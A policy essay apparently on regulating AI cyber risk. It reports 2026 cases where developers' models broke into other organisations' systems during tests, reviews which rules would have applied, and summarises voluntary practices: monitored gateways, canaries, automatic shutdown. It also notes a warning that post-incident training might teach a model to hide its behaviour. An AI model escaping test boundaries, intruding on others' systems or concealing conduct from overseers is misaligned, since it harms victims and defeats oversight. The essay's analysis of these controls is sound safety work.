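In 2026 four developers disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU lists the cases.

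| Developer | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies | May; disclosed on 18 September |
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face | July; disclosed on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Claude broke into three organisations | Disclosed on 30 July |
| Meta | Muse broke into one company | Disclosed on 5 August |

Google disclosed its case about four months late, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, so other cases probably remain unknown.

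All four companies have published safety policies, so the fifth developer in the example could be any of them during a badly run test. Most of the rules in this debate would not have helped, because they apply only when a developer releases a model or after someone has been hurt.

| Rule | When it applies | Would it have covered these tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model | No |
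| OpenAI's High level | Before deployment | No |
| OpenAI's Critical level | During development too | Only if the model had reached Critical |
| California's incident reports | At any stage, but generally only after an injury | Probably not |
| White House accord | Includes access to computer systems "in unexpected ways" | Yes, under each company's own standards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is better designed for this than most rules, because it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September, so no model had triggered that duty by the time of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Capability thresholds are generally weak here because a developer often learns that a model has crossed one by testing it, and the test itself can be dangerous.

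Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. A government team that ran 1,000 tests under the same conditions would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one. Testing before release is therefore a poor way to find behaviour this rare, and developers also have to monitor all their own runs. Anthropic's August risk report covers unreleased models, monitoring of internal use and isolation of models during training and tests, and a common standard could require the same coverage from every developer.

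### The practices of October 2026

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October deal directly with training and evaluation. They fall into five stages, according to the National Law Review.

- **Prepare.** Give agents as few permissions as possible, send their traffic through a monitored gateway, and start a run only when the company's leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect.** Monitor the model, its software tools, the machine and the network. Plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent gets outside its boundaries.
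- **Respond.** Shut down the agent automatically, pause similar ones, and keep logs that let investigators reconstruct what happened.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from clean copies, then check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
- **Report.** Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet legal reporting duties, and share further details with CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily.

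The practices fit the known failures well. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model access to the internet, and the agencies tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit such mistakes. They also warn that further training after an incident might teach a model to hide its behaviour, so recovery must not make later incidents harder to detect.

The practices are voluntary, but the law-firm summary expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A company that suffered a break-in could then argue in court that the developer had ignored well-known precautions. Amodei wants to keep that pressure, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability.

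MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its main guidance on responding to computer incidents, perhaps with a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways. The plan has no deadlines.

To find out whether the practices work, the agencies would need the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a developer reports six near misses one year and twelve the next. The developer has become safer if its test runs rose from 100,000 to 400,000, but less safe if they stayed the same. Anthropic's figure of 141,000 runs shows that companies can supply this number.

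### Open-weight and Chinese models

Rules for American companies lose some of their value when a similar model is available elsewhere. AISI found that open-weight models match closed ones four to seven months older on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how soon that happens. Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January that can find flaws in mail servers, and offers that ability only to vetted defenders. By that estimate, a comparable open-weight model would follow between May and August, and anyone could remove its safeguards. Restricted access would protect the accountancy firm until then, but afterwards the firm would be protected only if it had updated its server.

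Open-weight models need strict tests before release, because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The tests should also measure what a model can do without safeguards, since a determined attacker will use that version. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before the release of its weights, but they could not have stopped that release.

The White House's testing framework reportedly excludes foreign models. Its text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it also exempts American open-weight models. The White House could resolve this by publishing the categories of models the framework covers.

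Chinese developers have some common texts besides the voluntary commitments of 2024. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a risk framework that treats cyberattack as a severe risk. A lack of shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a standard that includes China. Whether companies act on these texts matters more, and Kimi K3's weak safeguards are a bad sign for at least one company. Repeating the same safeguard tests on Chinese and American models every six months would show more clearly whether companies are acting on them.

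#### If only American companies slow down

The strongest fear about a strict American standard is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, which he puts at six to twelve months at most.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI overall, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. They would have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

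A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on what kind of slowdown it requires. If American companies keep building but hold models back for longer before release, Chinese companies get fewer new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or grow. If a rule limits computing power or the use of AI in research, American companies lose part of their lead, though probably not all of it. Most proposals for a common cyber standard are of the first kind, since they would delay release until safeguards are ready. Fear of China is therefore a weaker objection to a cyber standard than to a general slowdown.

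A short delay may not be enough for the larger dangers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is far shorter than that, he thinks it would probably require an agreement with China. His argument concerns control over systems much more capable than today's. For cyberattacks, even a few months are useful because they give defenders time to find and patch flaws.

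In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian doubts that the United States will ever consider its lead over China large enough to slow down. She asked people in Washington how large the lead would need to be, and none had a clear answer. Without one, the argument that the United States must get ahead first can block regulation permanently. Anyone who opposes a standard because of China should say how many months of lead would be enough for them to accept one.

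Future release delays could test ChinaTalk's argument. Suppose American developers held back a new generation of models for three months, and AISI recorded when open-weight models matched it on cyber tasks. If Chinese developers depend mainly on released American models, open-weight models should catch up about three months later than expected. If they catch up on the original schedule, Chinese progress is more independent than ChinaTalk argues, and a standard that covers only American companies would give defenders less time.
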